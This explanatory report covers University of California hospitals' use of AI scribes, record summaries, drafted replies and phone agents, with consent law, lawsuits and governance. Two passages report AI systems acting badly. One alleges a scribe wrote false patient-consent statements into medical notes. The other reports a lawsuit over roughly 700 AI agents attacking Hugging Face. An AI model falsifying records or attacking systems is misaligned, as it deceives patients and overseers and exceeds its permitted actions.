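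Starting with residents makes more sense than starting with first-year students, because residents have already written many notes themselves. But emergency departments are a demanding place to learn. Several people may be talking at once and the patient may be very sick, and Raka and colleagues want trainees to trust a scribe less in these conditions. UC Davis Health says that analysis of effectiveness, safety and health equity will guide any expansion, but it doesn't mention testing whether the residents' own reasoning or writing changes. It could test this fairly easily by having them write a few notes without the scribe at the start and end of the pilot.

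A UCSF handout on using Abridge, written for residents and the doctors who supervise them, describes it as UCSF Health's AI scribe, so UCSF seems to have switched from Ambience, the product in its published studies. In its *Bridges Curriculum Generative Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy*, UCSF expects people who use AI to know a subject well enough to verify the output. If UCSF applied this strictly to scribes, most beginners couldn't use them.

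UC's medical schools have added general information about AI and its uses in healthcare to some lectures, the Daily Bruin reported, and Andriole said some students are still hesitant to use the tools. Even experienced doctors often miss errors in AI drafts, and a lecture about AI is unlikely to teach students to notice when a well-written note leaves out a symptom. Few medical schools seem to teach this skill. In May 2026, Raka and colleagues checked the public materials of the 25 American medical schools with the most federal research funding. Two had made AI a formal part of the core curriculum, and none explicitly covered AI scribes.

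Educators broadly agree that trainees should do their own thinking before they see the AI's draft. Shafazand, Bowers and Jayaraman (2026), in *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education*, want trainees to write their own assessment and plan before reading a draft, and to see some patients without AI. Their paper lists the scribe company Suki among its affiliations, so support for this safeguard extends beyond skeptics. *Re-Centering Clinical Documentation in the Age of AI Scribes* proposes withholding AI scribes until trainees have shown that they can write a good note alone.

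*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a Yale study in which all 104 first-year students wrote a note after examining an actor. Then 47 volunteers saw Abridge's AI-generated note on the same encounter and revised their own. Fourth-year students scored both versions without knowing which was which, and found little difference. The only clear change was a slight drop in scores for the line stating why the patient had come, probably because the AI usually left out how long the symptoms had lasted and some students copied its shorter style.

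Nine of the 12 weakest students improved after seeing the AI's note, and Talwalkar and colleagues suggest that scribes could help such students. But most of the strongest students got worse, and scores tend to move toward the average on a second try even without an AI note. The study is mildly reassuring about the safeguard, but it can't show what happens to students who start from the AI's draft every day for a year, as busy residents are likely to do.

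### How to test the memory claim

A hospital could test the effect on memory with about 40 doctors. Each would use a scribe on randomly chosen clinic days and write their own notes on the others. The scribe would record visits on all days, with patients' permission, but doctors wouldn't see its drafts on the days they wrote their own notes. Comparing each doctor with themselves controls for differences in memory between doctors. This design would also work better than adding a memory quiz to a trial like UCLA's, *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, in which physicians with a scribe used it for only about three visits in ten.

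Two or three weeks later, researchers would ask each doctor about 20 patients, ten from days with the scribe and ten from days without it. Without opening the record, the doctor would try to recall why each patient came in, what they decided together, and what the patient said about work or family. A grader who didn't know which days involved the scribe would check the answers against the recordings. All the questions should come in a single session, since doctors who expected another quiz might start memorizing. If scores for individual visits had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and scribes affected most doctors similarly, 400 visits with the scribe and 400 without would give about an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point drop in recall.

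The doctors would then read each note for 15 seconds and answer again. If they did worse on scribe days before reading the notes, the likely cause would be not having written the notes themselves. If they did worse only after reading them, the layout of the AI's notes would be the more likely cause. If the difference disappeared after they read the notes, forgetting would matter much less at follow-up visits, though it could still make drafts harder to check.

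## What must patients be told, and what happens to their data?

In California, a doctor needs permission from everyone in the room before an AI scribe records a visit. Hospitals generally don't have to tell patients when a doctor reads an AI summary of their record, or when AI drafts a message that a licensed clinician reviews before sending. UCSF, UC San Diego and UC Davis say they delete visit recordings within about a month. Other California health systems face lawsuits from patients who say doctors recorded them without permission.

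### Permission to record

California makes it a crime to intentionally record a confidential conversation without every participant's consent. Under Public.law's *Penal Code section 632*, each violation can bring a fine of up to $2,500, imprisonment, or both. Patients can also sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, according to Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), a lawsuit against two California health systems.

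A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably suggest that at least one participant wants it kept among the participants. A medical visit almost certainly qualifies. If a patient brings her husband, the doctor needs his consent as well as hers.

A separate section of the code requires everyone's consent to record a call on a cell or cordless phone, whether or not the call is confidential, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA)*. The law firm Paul Hastings says the California Supreme Court has applied this section to people on the call as well as to eavesdroppers. UC San Diego therefore needs permission to record a colonoscopy call on one of these phones, even though its own phone agent is a party to the call.

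The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Healthcare Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) advises doctors to ask patients for consent before recording each visit. Spoken consent is enough if it is explicit and the doctor notes it in the record, but a sign in the waiting room isn't. If a patient withdraws consent, the doctor should stop recording immediately.

The guide isn't legal advice, and it is more detailed than the statute, which requires consent but doesn't specify how a doctor must get it. If a patient hears that an app is recording and keeps talking, a court might have to decide whether the patient consented.

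The guide's sample script tells the patient that an AI tool will record audio, that the doctor will check the note, and that refusing won't affect their care. Sisson's *Does AI belong in the exam room?* quotes in full a shorter version suggested by Abridge, the scribe company that UC Davis uses. In that version, the doctor mentions a tool that records the conversation, explains that it means less time on the computer, and asks if that is okay.

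A patient who says yes to the shorter version has probably agreed to the recording, but the doctor hasn't mentioned AI or said that the audio goes to an outside company. The patients suing the two health systems say they got no clear notice of either.

### Telling patients that AI wrote something

California's AB 3030 requires hospitals and clinics to tell patients when generative AI has produced a message about their health, and to explain in the message how to reach a human. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to The National Law Review.

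The text of *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)* in AGORA requires a prominent notice at the beginning of a letter or email, and one displayed throughout an online chat or video. On the phone, the patient must hear the notice at the start and end of the call.

Under the law, hospitals don't have to include the notice if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message, or if the message is about administrative matters such as scheduling and billing.

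AB 3030 doesn't define how carefully the provider has to review a message. In the simulation described earlier, the doctors who sent dangerous drafts unedited may have read every word and missed the mistake, and that reading would probably satisfy the law. A doctor who clicks "send" after two seconds probably hasn't read the draft, but the patient couldn't tell. The exemption also depends on who reviews the draft. California doesn't license medical assistants, so a clinic that lets them approve clinical drafts would probably need to include the notice.

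The exemption for administrative matters could be hard to apply to phone calls. A call to move an appointment is administrative, but it may stop being so if the patient mentions black stools and the agent responds. By then it is too late to give the notice at the start of the call, and a patient who hangs up early won't hear the notice at the end. The simplest solution is for the agent to say it is an AI at the start of every call and again before any planned ending.

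Another law, AB 489, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *California’s AB 489 Signed into Law*, it prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed medical professionals, including through misleading titles, letters after a name or phrases that imply clinical authority. UC San Diego clearly couldn't have its phone agent introduce itself as "Nurse Emily". It is harder to say whether an agent implies clinical authority by confidently telling a patient when to stop a blood thinner. Announcing that it is an AI would help, but might not be enough.

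California added more laws in September 2026. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* counts more than twenty new laws related to AI, and the law firm expects three of them to affect health care significantly. *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026) reports that one change protects the right of doctors and other licensed providers to use their own judgment when they work with AI. This matches the description of AB 2575 from National Nurses United, a union that supported the bill. The union says the bill also prevents companies and hospitals that use AI from escaping liability by blaming the health worker who used it.

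The bill AB 1979 could matter more for phone agents. It would bar hospitals from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licensed professional. Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* reports that lawmakers sent the bill to Governor Gavin Newsom and that it would take effect on January 1, 2027, if he signed it. Under such a rule, an agent might be allowed to read out instructions that a doctor has approved. But working out which instructions apply to a patient on three heart drugs could be a clinical function, even if the agent gets the answer right.

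### Sharing records with a company

The main federal privacy law, HIPAA, lets a hospital share patients' information with a company that helps it provide care or run its business. The hospital and the company must first sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, that limits how the company can use the information and requires the company to keep it secure. UC would need such a contract for any of its four tools whose data is handled by an outside company.

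UCSF, UC Davis and Abridge all describe their scribes as HIPAA-compliant. This is reassuring about security, but it doesn't mean the doctor asked before recording. The California Telehealth Resource Center says HIPAA compliance alone isn't enough.

California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act generally prohibits health care providers from disclosing a patient's information without authorization. If a provider negligently releases it, the patient can claim $1,000 without proving harm.

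Lawyers and hospitals are likely to disagree most about whether sending a scribe's audio to a company is a disclosure that requires written permission. Lawyers suing Sharp HealthCare in San Diego argue that it is, according to *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025). The California Telehealth Resource Center says written consent isn't necessary if the hospital uses the scribe only for documentation.

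The center's position seems more likely to be right for an ordinary scribe. The act has an exception for companies that process medical data for a health care provider, and hospitals could hardly use online medical records without it. But the exception fits less well if the company also uses the recordings to improve its own products.

### The rules for each tool

The table applies these laws to the four tools.

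| Tool | Permission to record | Notice that AI was involved | Where the law is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | Needed from everyone in the room | Not needed under AB 3030 for text a licensed provider has reviewed | Whether sending audio to the company needs written authorization |
| Record summary | Not needed, since nobody is recording | Not needed under AB 3030 if only clinicians see it | What a company may do with the data beyond writing the summary |
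| Draft reply | Not needed | Needed for clinical messages unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | How careful the review has to be |
| Phone agent | Needed from everyone on the call if the hospital records it | Needed at the start and end of clinical calls, but not for scheduling alone | When a scheduling call becomes clinical, and whether a live transcript without saved audio is a recording |

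UC San Diego does more than AB 3030 requires. Singh reported a "universal AI disclosure" when its clinicians use AI for documentation, and the hospital also adds a disclosure to AI-assisted replies by default. At least one patient knew that the phone agent was AI and praised it as such, but UC San Diego hasn't published the agent's opening words.

Patients are least likely to hear about AI summaries of their records. Clinicians at UC San Diego open these summaries more than 100,000 times a week. UC San Diego Health's public page on AI describes drafted notes, messages and phone scheduling separately, but its closest reference to summaries is a phrase about "highlighting key information". This doesn't seem to break any disclosure rule, but a patient whose doctor missed something in their file might want to know that the doctor had read a summary instead.

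If UC adds ChatGPT to its medical records software, it could easily explain this on the same page. Asking permission before every summary would be much less practical, because doctors often prepare before the patient arrives. But a general notice alone wouldn't let patients opt out.

### From the microphone to deletion

The phone a UCSF doctor uses to record a visit doesn't store the audio, according to UCSF (2025). The patient can ask the doctor to pause the recording at any time. With Abridge, the audio goes to servers outside the hospital. UC Davis chose only vendors that use servers in the United States, Leiserowitz of UC Davis told UC Davis Health (2025).

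UCSF Health tells patients that only their clinician can access the draft note before editing it. After that, the care team and authorized staff can read the note, and patients can see it in MyChart.

UCSF Health permanently deletes recordings within 30 days, and UC San Diego keeps its scribe data for at most 30 days. UC Davis has given two periods. Leiserowitz said that recordings are deleted within 10 days, while UC Davis Health's *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*, a page for patients, lists 30 days. The hospital may have changed its policy or used the longer figure to be safe, but it should give patients one answer.

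Keeping recordings for less time would reduce the amount of audio a hacker could steal. If each use of UC San Diego's scribe produced one recording and the hospital kept them all for 30 days, it would have about 10,000 recordings in storage at any time for every 500 active users. With a 10-day limit, it would have about 3,300.

Hoag, another California health system, deletes recordings even sooner. Its patient consent form, *Consent to Use of AI Scribe*, states that Hoag destroys the recording once the clinician has finalized the note. This gives patients more privacy, but nobody can check the note against the audio later.

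UCSF Health and UC Davis Health promise to delete recordings but don't mention transcripts. A word-for-word transcript can be as revealing as the audio, so patients would benefit from a promise that covers both. Singh's statement about UC San Diego uses the broader term "data". UCLA Health and UC Irvine's retention periods are harder to find. Scribe companies usually store both audio and transcripts only temporarily, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, but each company and hospital has its own rules.

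Patients can't check the note against the recording they consented to, which only UCSF Health and its vendor can use. UCSF Health doesn't give patients copies because it considers the recording a temporary aid, not part of the official record. It also generally prohibits patients from making their own recordings, citing California's protections for staff privacy. A patient who finds a mistake in the note can ask the care team to correct it, but will have to rely on memory.

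A judge in Washington State has accepted a similar argument. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge ruled, in one of the first such decisions in the country, that patients have no right to exam-room audio because it is an administrative aid like handwritten notes. The decision doesn't bind California's courts. A reasonable compromise would be to let patients ask the hospital to keep the audio while it investigates a disputed note.

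### How the campuses ask

UC San Diego has the strictest consent process that any UC campus has described publicly. It told Sisson that it uses a scribe from the company Nabla and gets written consent once a year and spoken consent from everyone in the room at each visit. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told Sisson that hospitals shouldn't ask only once or hide the request in a pile of paperwork. Asking aloud at each visit largely avoids both problems.

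UCSF Health also promises to ask before using a scribe. UC Davis Health's patient page instead tells patients that their clinician "is using Abridge" and that they can let the clinician know if they object. This sounds more like an opt-out than a request for permission. UC Davis says it emphasizes face-to-face discussions with patients, so its clinicians may well ask everyone before recording, but a patient who reads the page could think that not objecting counts as consent.

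### Can the companies train AI on the recordings?

UCSF Health tells patients it uses the recordings only to write their notes, not for research or training. The public descriptions of scribes at UC Davis and UC San Diego don't address training, so patients there would have to ask.

The contract between the hospital and the AI company usually determines what happens to patients' data. According to LAist, contracts differ on whether companies may train models on the data, keep it or share it, and Kaiser Permanente says that nobody uses its data to train models. UC could publish the clauses that cover patient data without revealing prices.

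Abridge's own policy is less clear. In 2020, the company said it had trained its models on 10,000 hours of conversations, with identifying details removed and the patients' informed consent. Sisson couldn't find out whether Abridge also trains on conversations from its current hospital customers, and the company didn't respond to his request for comment.

HIPAA generally stops protecting information once it can't reasonably be linked to a patient. The company could therefore promise in a contract not to train on "patient data" and still be allowed to use conversations with the names removed. Identifying details are harder to remove safely from conversations than from lab results, because a patient who describes an unusual accident, a small town and a rare disease may be recognizable without a name.

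Training AI on patient recordings can also affect whether the recording was legal. In lawsuits over other software, federal judges in California have disagreed about whether a vendor is the customer's tool or an outsider listening in. Some judges consider whether the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes. A clear ban on training would therefore protect UC as well as its patients.

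### The lawsuits

Jose Saucedo's case against Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system unconnected to UC, seems to be the first of the California suits. His lawyers filed it on November 26, 2025, about seven months after Abridge (2025) announced that Sharp was introducing the company's scribe. De Marco reported that Saucedo says he learned only from reading the notes that a clinic had recorded his July appointment. The notes included a statement that he had consented, which he denies.

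According to the lawsuit, the clinic apologized, acknowledged the recording and told him it could stay on the company's servers for about a month. His lawyers estimate that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. They want damages, corrected medical records and a court order against using the scribe without proper consent. Sharp told Sisson that patient safety and privacy are its top priorities but that it can't comment on pending litigation.

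At $5,000 per violation, damages could reach $500 million if there was one violation for each of 100,000 patients. To win close to that amount, Saucedo would have to persuade the court to treat the patients as a group and show that large numbers of them hadn't consented, though some Sharp doctors may have asked every patient for consent.

The allegation about the notes could be the most useful one for UC. Saucedo says Abridge automatically added statements that patients had consented, even when nobody had asked them. If that is true, the notes can't serve as evidence of consent, and every patient's file could contain the same false statement. Hospitals can avoid this by having clinicians enter each patient's answer themselves.

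Three patients represented by Potter Handy sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in Northern California on April 8, 2026. They say both health systems used Abridge to record them and send the audio outside the hospital without informed consent. They are suing under the federal Wiretap Act and California laws, including those on recording and medical privacy.

The federal claim looks weaker than the state one, because federal law usually allows a recording if one person in the conversation agrees to it, and a doctor who starts a scribe has presumably agreed. Under California's rule, one person's agreement isn't enough. Alston & Bird, a law firm, points out that the suit is about the recording itself as well as how the hospitals used the data. A hospital that deleted every recording the same day could still lose if its doctors hadn't asked patients for permission to record.

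No court appears to have ruled on whether the hospitals in either suit broke the law. The Sharp case was still open in April 2026, according to eMarketer's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. In May, Holland & Knight (2026) listed it alongside *Stewart v. Kurien*, a case in California state court that also concerns recordings of medical visits.

Patients have since sued in other states. O'Brien (2026) reported in November, in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, that plaintiffs in a Pennsylvania class action over Abridge accuse health care providers of breaking the state's wiretapping law. A parent in Ohio is suing Dayton Children's Hospital, alleging that Abridge used recordings of children's visits to improve its products and that nobody mentioned the scribe was on. The hospital told Van Alstin that it strongly disputes the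 allegations (*Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*).

None of these suits is against UC, but UC Davis uses Abridge and UCSF seems to use it too. That doesn't mean their doctors fail to ask for consent. A ruling against Sharp or Sutter might not apply directly to UC, because public institutions have some legal protections that private hospitals lack, but it would still give UC a good reason to check what its doctors tell patients before recording.

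### What patients think

In a 2023 survey, about two-thirds of American adults had low trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and more than half had low trust that it would make sure an AI tool didn't harm them. The results appear in Nong and Platt's *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Singh cited in his August presentation. Most patients hadn't yet encountered an AI scribe when they were surveyed, so opinions may have changed.

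Singh also presented an early study in which patients with more exposure to AI tools tended to trust them more. Using the tools may reassure people, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it. If that is the main reason for the result, introducing more AI won't do much to reassure patients who distrust it.

UC Davis surveyed its patients to help plan its introduction of AI transcription. Leiserowitz said that security was a major concern and that the hospital learned it had to explain what the scribe could and couldn't do. The hospital's promises about American servers and quick deletion address the security concern, but they don't help a patient who would rather not be recorded.

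How a doctor explains the scribe may affect whether patients accept it. *Ambient AI Lawsuit Highlights Importance of Patient Consent*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 103 patients and 18 clinicians. Patients' willingness to accept a scribe was related to their trust and to how much detail they got when the doctor asked for consent. If a fuller explanation makes patients more likely to refuse, hospitals that want to increase use have a reason to keep it short. But consent means little if patients agree only because they don't know about the outside company.

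Some patients don't get a real choice about being recorded. American Community Media's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* describes a woman named Pacheco whose Kaiser doctor, instead of asking her, told her that the recording app would be on. She hesitated, then refused, and the doctor stopped recording. Other patients might go along with it to avoid annoying a doctor they depend on. According to the article, some clinics also put the consent request deep in their intake paperwork, where patients can easily miss it.

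UC's campuses don't appear to have published how many patients refuse a scribe. The number can't be inferred from how often doctors use the scribe, since they may have their own reasons for leaving it off.

UC could find the refusal rate without another survey. The California Telehealth Resource Center suggests recording in each chart whether the patient agreed or declined, and a hospital could count those entries. It should separate the results by clinic, language and type of visit, because a patient who accepts recording at a visit for a sore knee may not want it in a therapy session. It should also check any clinic where nobody refuses, since the doctors there may not be asking.

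## Who decides which tools spread across UC?

Each UC medical center seems to decide for itself which AI tools its staff use. The Regents oversee the hospitals and the UC Health division coordinates them, but neither appears to approve individual tools. UC San Diego has published an unusually clear outline of its process, which ends with a committee of 16 voting members. The systemwide OpenAI agreement that UC announced two days after the Regents' discussion probably doesn't cover the hospitals.

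### The Regents, the division and the campuses

Six chancellors sit on the Health Services Committee, so they help oversee the hospitals on the campuses they run. UC President James Milliken and Governor Newsom were also members in November 2025 because of their offices, according to a UC Board of Regents notice.

The committee probably gets much of its information about the system from Rubin's division. In May, the UC Office of the President wrote that UC Health would "identify opportunities" to update the committee as its work advanced. That gives the division a good deal of freedom to choose what it reports and when.

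*UC Regents committee evaluates implications of AI in health care* (Winward, 2024) reports that Atul Butte, then UC Health's chief data scientist, told another Regents committee in July 2024 that UC Health was responsible for systemwide governance of AI in health care. The division seems to have less central control than that suggests. The Office of the President describes the division's core work as spreading effective practices and keeping systemwide policy consistent. The division has also cut central staff and relies more on experts at the campuses. Since the medical centers provide most of its money, it would struggle to impose a tool they didn't want.

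At the 2024 meeting, the regents asked some of the same questions that came up in November 2026. Janet Reilly, who chaired the board, asked how a public university could stay at the cutting edge without enough funding. Matthew Lungren of Microsoft suggested partnerships with companies. When a regent asked how UC would protect patients' privacy in such partnerships, Butte said it draws up privacy contracts case by case. Mayté Frías, the staff advisor-designate to the Regents, doubted that AI could avoid worsening health inequalities.

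Longhurst also told the regents that UC San Diego was expanding its pilot of AI-drafted replies to dozens more clinics and hundreds more clinicians. The drafts hadn't saved doctors significant time, but he said they reduced mental effort. So the hospital expanded the tool for a benefit other than the one it had tested most carefully. The decision may well have been right, since less tiring work is a real benefit. But the same thing could happen with the phone agents unless UC Health decides in advance how to measure success.

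### Who must approve ChatGPT?

The Daily Bruin didn't identify the administrators who must approve ChatGPT, but the tool probably needs more than one kind of approval.

UC has had a systemwide agreement with OpenAI since June 2024, according to UC Procurement's *OpenAI* (2024). It lasts three years, with two optional one-year extensions, and covers ChatGPT Edu and ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large organizations. Its terms include a business associate agreement for patients' data. Staff from the health systems at UCSF, UCLA, Irvine and Davis worked on it.

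That agreement lets a campus buy a product but doesn't require it to. It also predates ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version that connects to Epic, by about a year and a half, so UC may need to negotiate more terms.

Staff at each medical center then have to turn the connection on and set its limits. Even if Rubin's office endorsed ChatGPT, UC Irvine could leave the connection off, or let ChatGPT read visit notes but not medication lists. Adding ChatGPT at "all UC medical centers" could therefore mean several launches with different dates and rules.

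### A tool's route through UC San Diego

Singh outlined UC San Diego Health's approval process in his August presentation. An idea goes to the AI Thinkshop, a group that considers whether it is feasible. The Health AI Committee then considers whether it is the right thing to do and what safeguards it needs. Specialists in law, compliance, risk and cybersecurity advise during the process.

Singh didn't trace a particular tool through these stages, but the colonoscopy phone agent can illustrate them. The Thinkshop would need to know whether the software could find the right appointment in Epic and discuss laxatives sensibly. The committee would have to decide whether an AI system should discuss blood thinners with patients at all. If so, it could require the agent to pass certain questions to a nurse and staff to make test calls before the agent called any patients.

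Singh listed 16 people who vote on the committee and 12 who only advise it. The table groups them by role.

| Area | Voting members | Advisors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and ethics | Ethics, equity, patient safety, quality, patient experience | None |
| Clinical care | Nursing, radiology, outpatient care (two), surgery, patient flow | Student health |
| Technology | AI methods, health innovation, chief information officer, chief medical information officer | Information security, integration (three), transformational health, clinical informatics fellows (two) |
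| Law, money and labor | Billing | Legal, compliance, risk management, labor relations |

On paper, the committee could approve a tool against its lawyers' advice, but that seems unlikely because few hospital leaders would ignore a lawyer who told them a tool was illegal. The arrangement makes more sense for moderate risks, where lawyers and security staff tend to be cautious and clinicians can judge whether the benefit to patients justifies the risk.

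No committee seat is labeled as a patient's. The member for patient experience may represent patients' interests well, but that isn't the same as having a member who has received one of the calls. At least seven voting members are physicians. Nursing has one vote, which is a small share for a profession whose work the phone agent directly changes.

Some members also have a stake in the tools. Jeffrey Pan, who led the team behind the phone agent, holds the vote for health innovation. Aaron Boussina, who votes as the expert on AI methods, was the lead author of research on COMPOSER, a predictive tool that Singh presented as an example of AI lowering mortality. Excluding them would be a mistake, because people who have built tools know how they fail. A rule against voting on their own projects would deal with most of the problem, and UC San Diego may already have one.

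The committee will probably face harder decisions than the colonoscopy calls. Singh also presented results from a Utah pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic reviewed prescription refill requests. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases. The first physician to review those cases agreed with renewal 91 percent of the time, and at least one of two physicians agreed 97 percent of the time. At those rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first physician would disagree with about 65 of them, and neither physician would support about 22.

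Such a system is clearly feasible, so the Thinkshop's question wouldn't be much help. The committee would have to decide whether to count 65 errors or 22, and find out how many involved dangerous drugs. It would also need to know how often doctors disagree with each other about refills. The reports from the Regents' meeting don't mention any plan to let AI renew prescriptions at UC.

Approval also shouldn't be permanent. Clinicians at UC San Diego viewed AI summaries more than 10,000 times in the first week they were available, and weekly views have since grown roughly tenfold. An error too rare to notice at first could now turn up far more often, so a large rise in use would be a good reason for the committee to review a tool again.

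### UCSF and UCLA

UCLA's medical school created Andriole's post to lead its AI strategy, and she also directs a university center for AI in health. She considers it essential to evaluate how well the tools work, according to UCLA Health's *Radiological sciences professor is first-ever associate dean for Health AI Strategy*. She also told the Regents that "adoption and deployment has to be paired with monitoring and governance".

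UCLA's best safeguard is probably its randomized trials. It ran one for AI scribes and planned another for Epic's summary tool before introducing that tool more widely. Its monitoring after launch looks weaker, at least for discharge summaries, because the language model that reviews them is likely to miss omissions.

UCSF tends to introduce tools widely and study them as people use them, as it did with its scribe. In February 2026, UCSF launched ChatGPT Enterprise for the whole university community, with safeguards for medical data, according to its *Open AI's ChatGPT Enterprise*.

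UCSF promised users access to the latest OpenAI models, so the software will change after administrators approve it. A newer model will usually be better, but it could be worse at something that matters in a clinic, such as noticing that a patient has stopped taking a drug.

A medical center could check for this by keeping a fixed set of patient records, each with a list of facts that doctors agree a summary must include. Staff would test each new model on these records before clinicians used it. If the old model left out an important fact in 5 percent of summaries and the new one in 10 percent, a test with about 430 records would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and probably a better chance because both models would summarize the same patients.

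It would also help to know how often each campus rejects or withdraws a tool. If a committee has approved every proposal, the proposals may all have been excellent, or the committee may not have reviewed them carefully. Singh's slides list the tools UC San Diego has introduced but not those it has rejected. UCSF's apparent switch from Ambience to Abridge may be an example of a withdrawal, but the reason could have been price or convenience.

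### Testing first or keeping up

UC's own results support Gunasekaran's warning that AI often doesn't work as advertised. AI-drafted replies saved UC San Diego's doctors little or no time, and one of the two AI scribes in UCLA's trial barely changed how long physicians spent on notes.

Ganeshan's warning that UC could miss out is based partly on how much the industry spends on AI. That spending helps explain why the technology changes so quickly, but it doesn't show that any particular product helps patients. Her stronger point is that the large software platforms UC already uses can fall behind. When UC San Diego tested Epic's summary tool in 2024, the model behind it was already about a year old, and the results didn't appear until 2026. A hospital that rejected AI summaries because of those results would be judging a model that newer ones overtook long ago.

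Waiting can also hurt patients, since a good tool like Duke's Scout can help staff find things they would otherwise miss.

But careful testing can be quick. A hospital rarely gives a new tool to everyone on the same day, so it can choose at random who gets it first, as Wisconsin did with its scribe. UCLA's trial of Epic's summary tool is designed to last only 90 days. If Ganeshan's team ran a similar randomized trial of ChatGPT, UC could have much better evidence within a few months than the 100-clinician test can provide.

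The argument for introducing AI quickly is stronger for summaries than for phone agents. A hospital can switch off a read-only summary tool if it performs badly, and a doctor still reviews the summary before it affects a patient's care. An agent on the general phone line could fail to recognize an emergency on its first day. UC should be willing to introduce the two tools on different schedules.

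### The OpenAI agreement

On November 19, UC announced a new agreement with OpenAI that gives more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff access to ChatGPT Edu and to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to Faisal (2026), in *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex*. The agreement costs $1.2 million a year, or a little over $2 per person. That price covers basic models. More advanced models require paid credits, which UC gets at a 20 percent discount.

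The agreement runs from December 1, 2026 to December 1, 2027. *CSU went all-in on AI* (Farzan, 2026) reported that two months before the announcement, UC had no single systemwide AI product and no mandatory AI protocols. Campuses had been buying their own licenses under the 2024 agreement.

The new agreement covers academic programs and university operations but excludes hospitals and clinics, according to Faisal. That report comes from a small technology news site, but it is consistent with UC's published data rules. According to a newsletter from UC's Office of the President, staff there can use ChatGPT Edu with data classed P1 to P3 but need permission for P4. P4 is UC's most sensitive class and generally includes patients' records. UCSF's ChatGPT Enterprise, by contrast, has protections for P4 data.

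The staff total of 265,000 is harder to interpret because it appears to cover UC's entire workforce, including hospital employees. Some of those employees may get ChatGPT Edu for ordinary office work. Either way, a UCSF medical student who can use ChatGPT Edu to study for an exam shouldn't assume it's safe to paste in a patient's chart.

Many of the complaints about the agreement concern how UC made the decision. Professors help govern UC through the Academic Senate. In January, it circulated a report on AI that envisaged "collaborative consultation with administrative partners", according to a letter from its UC Riverside division (UCR Academic Senate, 2026). The Senate's executive body, the Academic Council, learned of the pending agreement on October 21, Faisal reported, and nine days later it asked Milliken to delay.

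Susannah Scott, who chairs the council, told Milliken that the council didn't oppose AI or giving researchers access to it. After the announcement, she wrote to him again that the Senate had learned of the final decision only an hour beforehand, the Daily Bruin reported. She wrote that faculty disagreed about the agreement itself, but "we are united in our concern about the decision-making process."

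UC says it did consult the faculty, according to Song (2026) on the Korean news site Wikitree. Both sides could be describing the same events. The council had four weeks' notice and a chance to object, which administrators might call consultation, but professors might reasonably expect a say before the university had mostly decided.

Some faculty also warned that the agreement could signal an "endorsement" of AI in all courses, according to The College Fix's *UC will pay $1.2M a year to give students access to ChatGPT* (2026). Milliken replied that the purchase doesn't require anyone to use the tools or set academic policy. The University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) argues that the Senate should have authority over AI, citing teaching, research and admissions.

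None of this is evidence that UC's doctors oppose putting ChatGPT in the medical record. But many of them are also professors, and they could make the same complaint if they learned of the final decision an hour before the public did.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, the day before the Regents discussed adding ChatGPT to patients' records. He alleges that the company endangered the public by failing to secure its models, after about 700 AI agents operated by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. A hospital's security advisors should consider the lawsuit before approving an OpenAI product, even though the allegation isn't about leaked patient records and the Epic connection can't change anything in a patient's file.

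### Nurses and other workers

Registered nurses at UC's hospitals belong to the California Nurses Association, an affiliate of National Nurses United, which supported AB 2575, the bill that protects clinicians' judgment. A nurse would want that protection if she thought the phone agent had given a patient the wrong instruction and a manager told her to trust the software.

The version of AB 1979 that lawmakers considered in April went further. It would have barred hospitals from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgment, according to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026). It would also have barred them from using AI to guide unlicensed staff through work that requires a license. The second ban addresses the risk that a hospital could replace a nurse with a lower-paid assistant who follows the AI's instructions. The bill would still have allowed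 AI to help with documentation and communication that don't involve professional judgment.

So far, AI most clearly threatens the jobs of human scribes, since most of the UW Health clinicians who used remote scribes have stopped using them. The current phone agents are less of a threat to nurses, because nurses still have to handle many of the patients' questions. An agent on the general phone line could affect many more jobs, including those of the clerks who book appointments.

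Whether nurses benefit from any time the agents save depends on what the hospital does with it. The hospital could let nurses spend longer with patients, or it could leave positions empty when people quit.

A seat for labor relations on UC San Diego's committee gives workers little protection. Its holder has no vote, and a hospital's labor relations staff normally represent management in dealings with unions. A union contract can protect them better by requiring the hospital to give notice or negotiate before it introduces a tool. UC San Diego could also give a committee vote to one of the nurses who take the phone agent's escalated calls, since they are likely to hear about its mistakes before anyone else on the committee.
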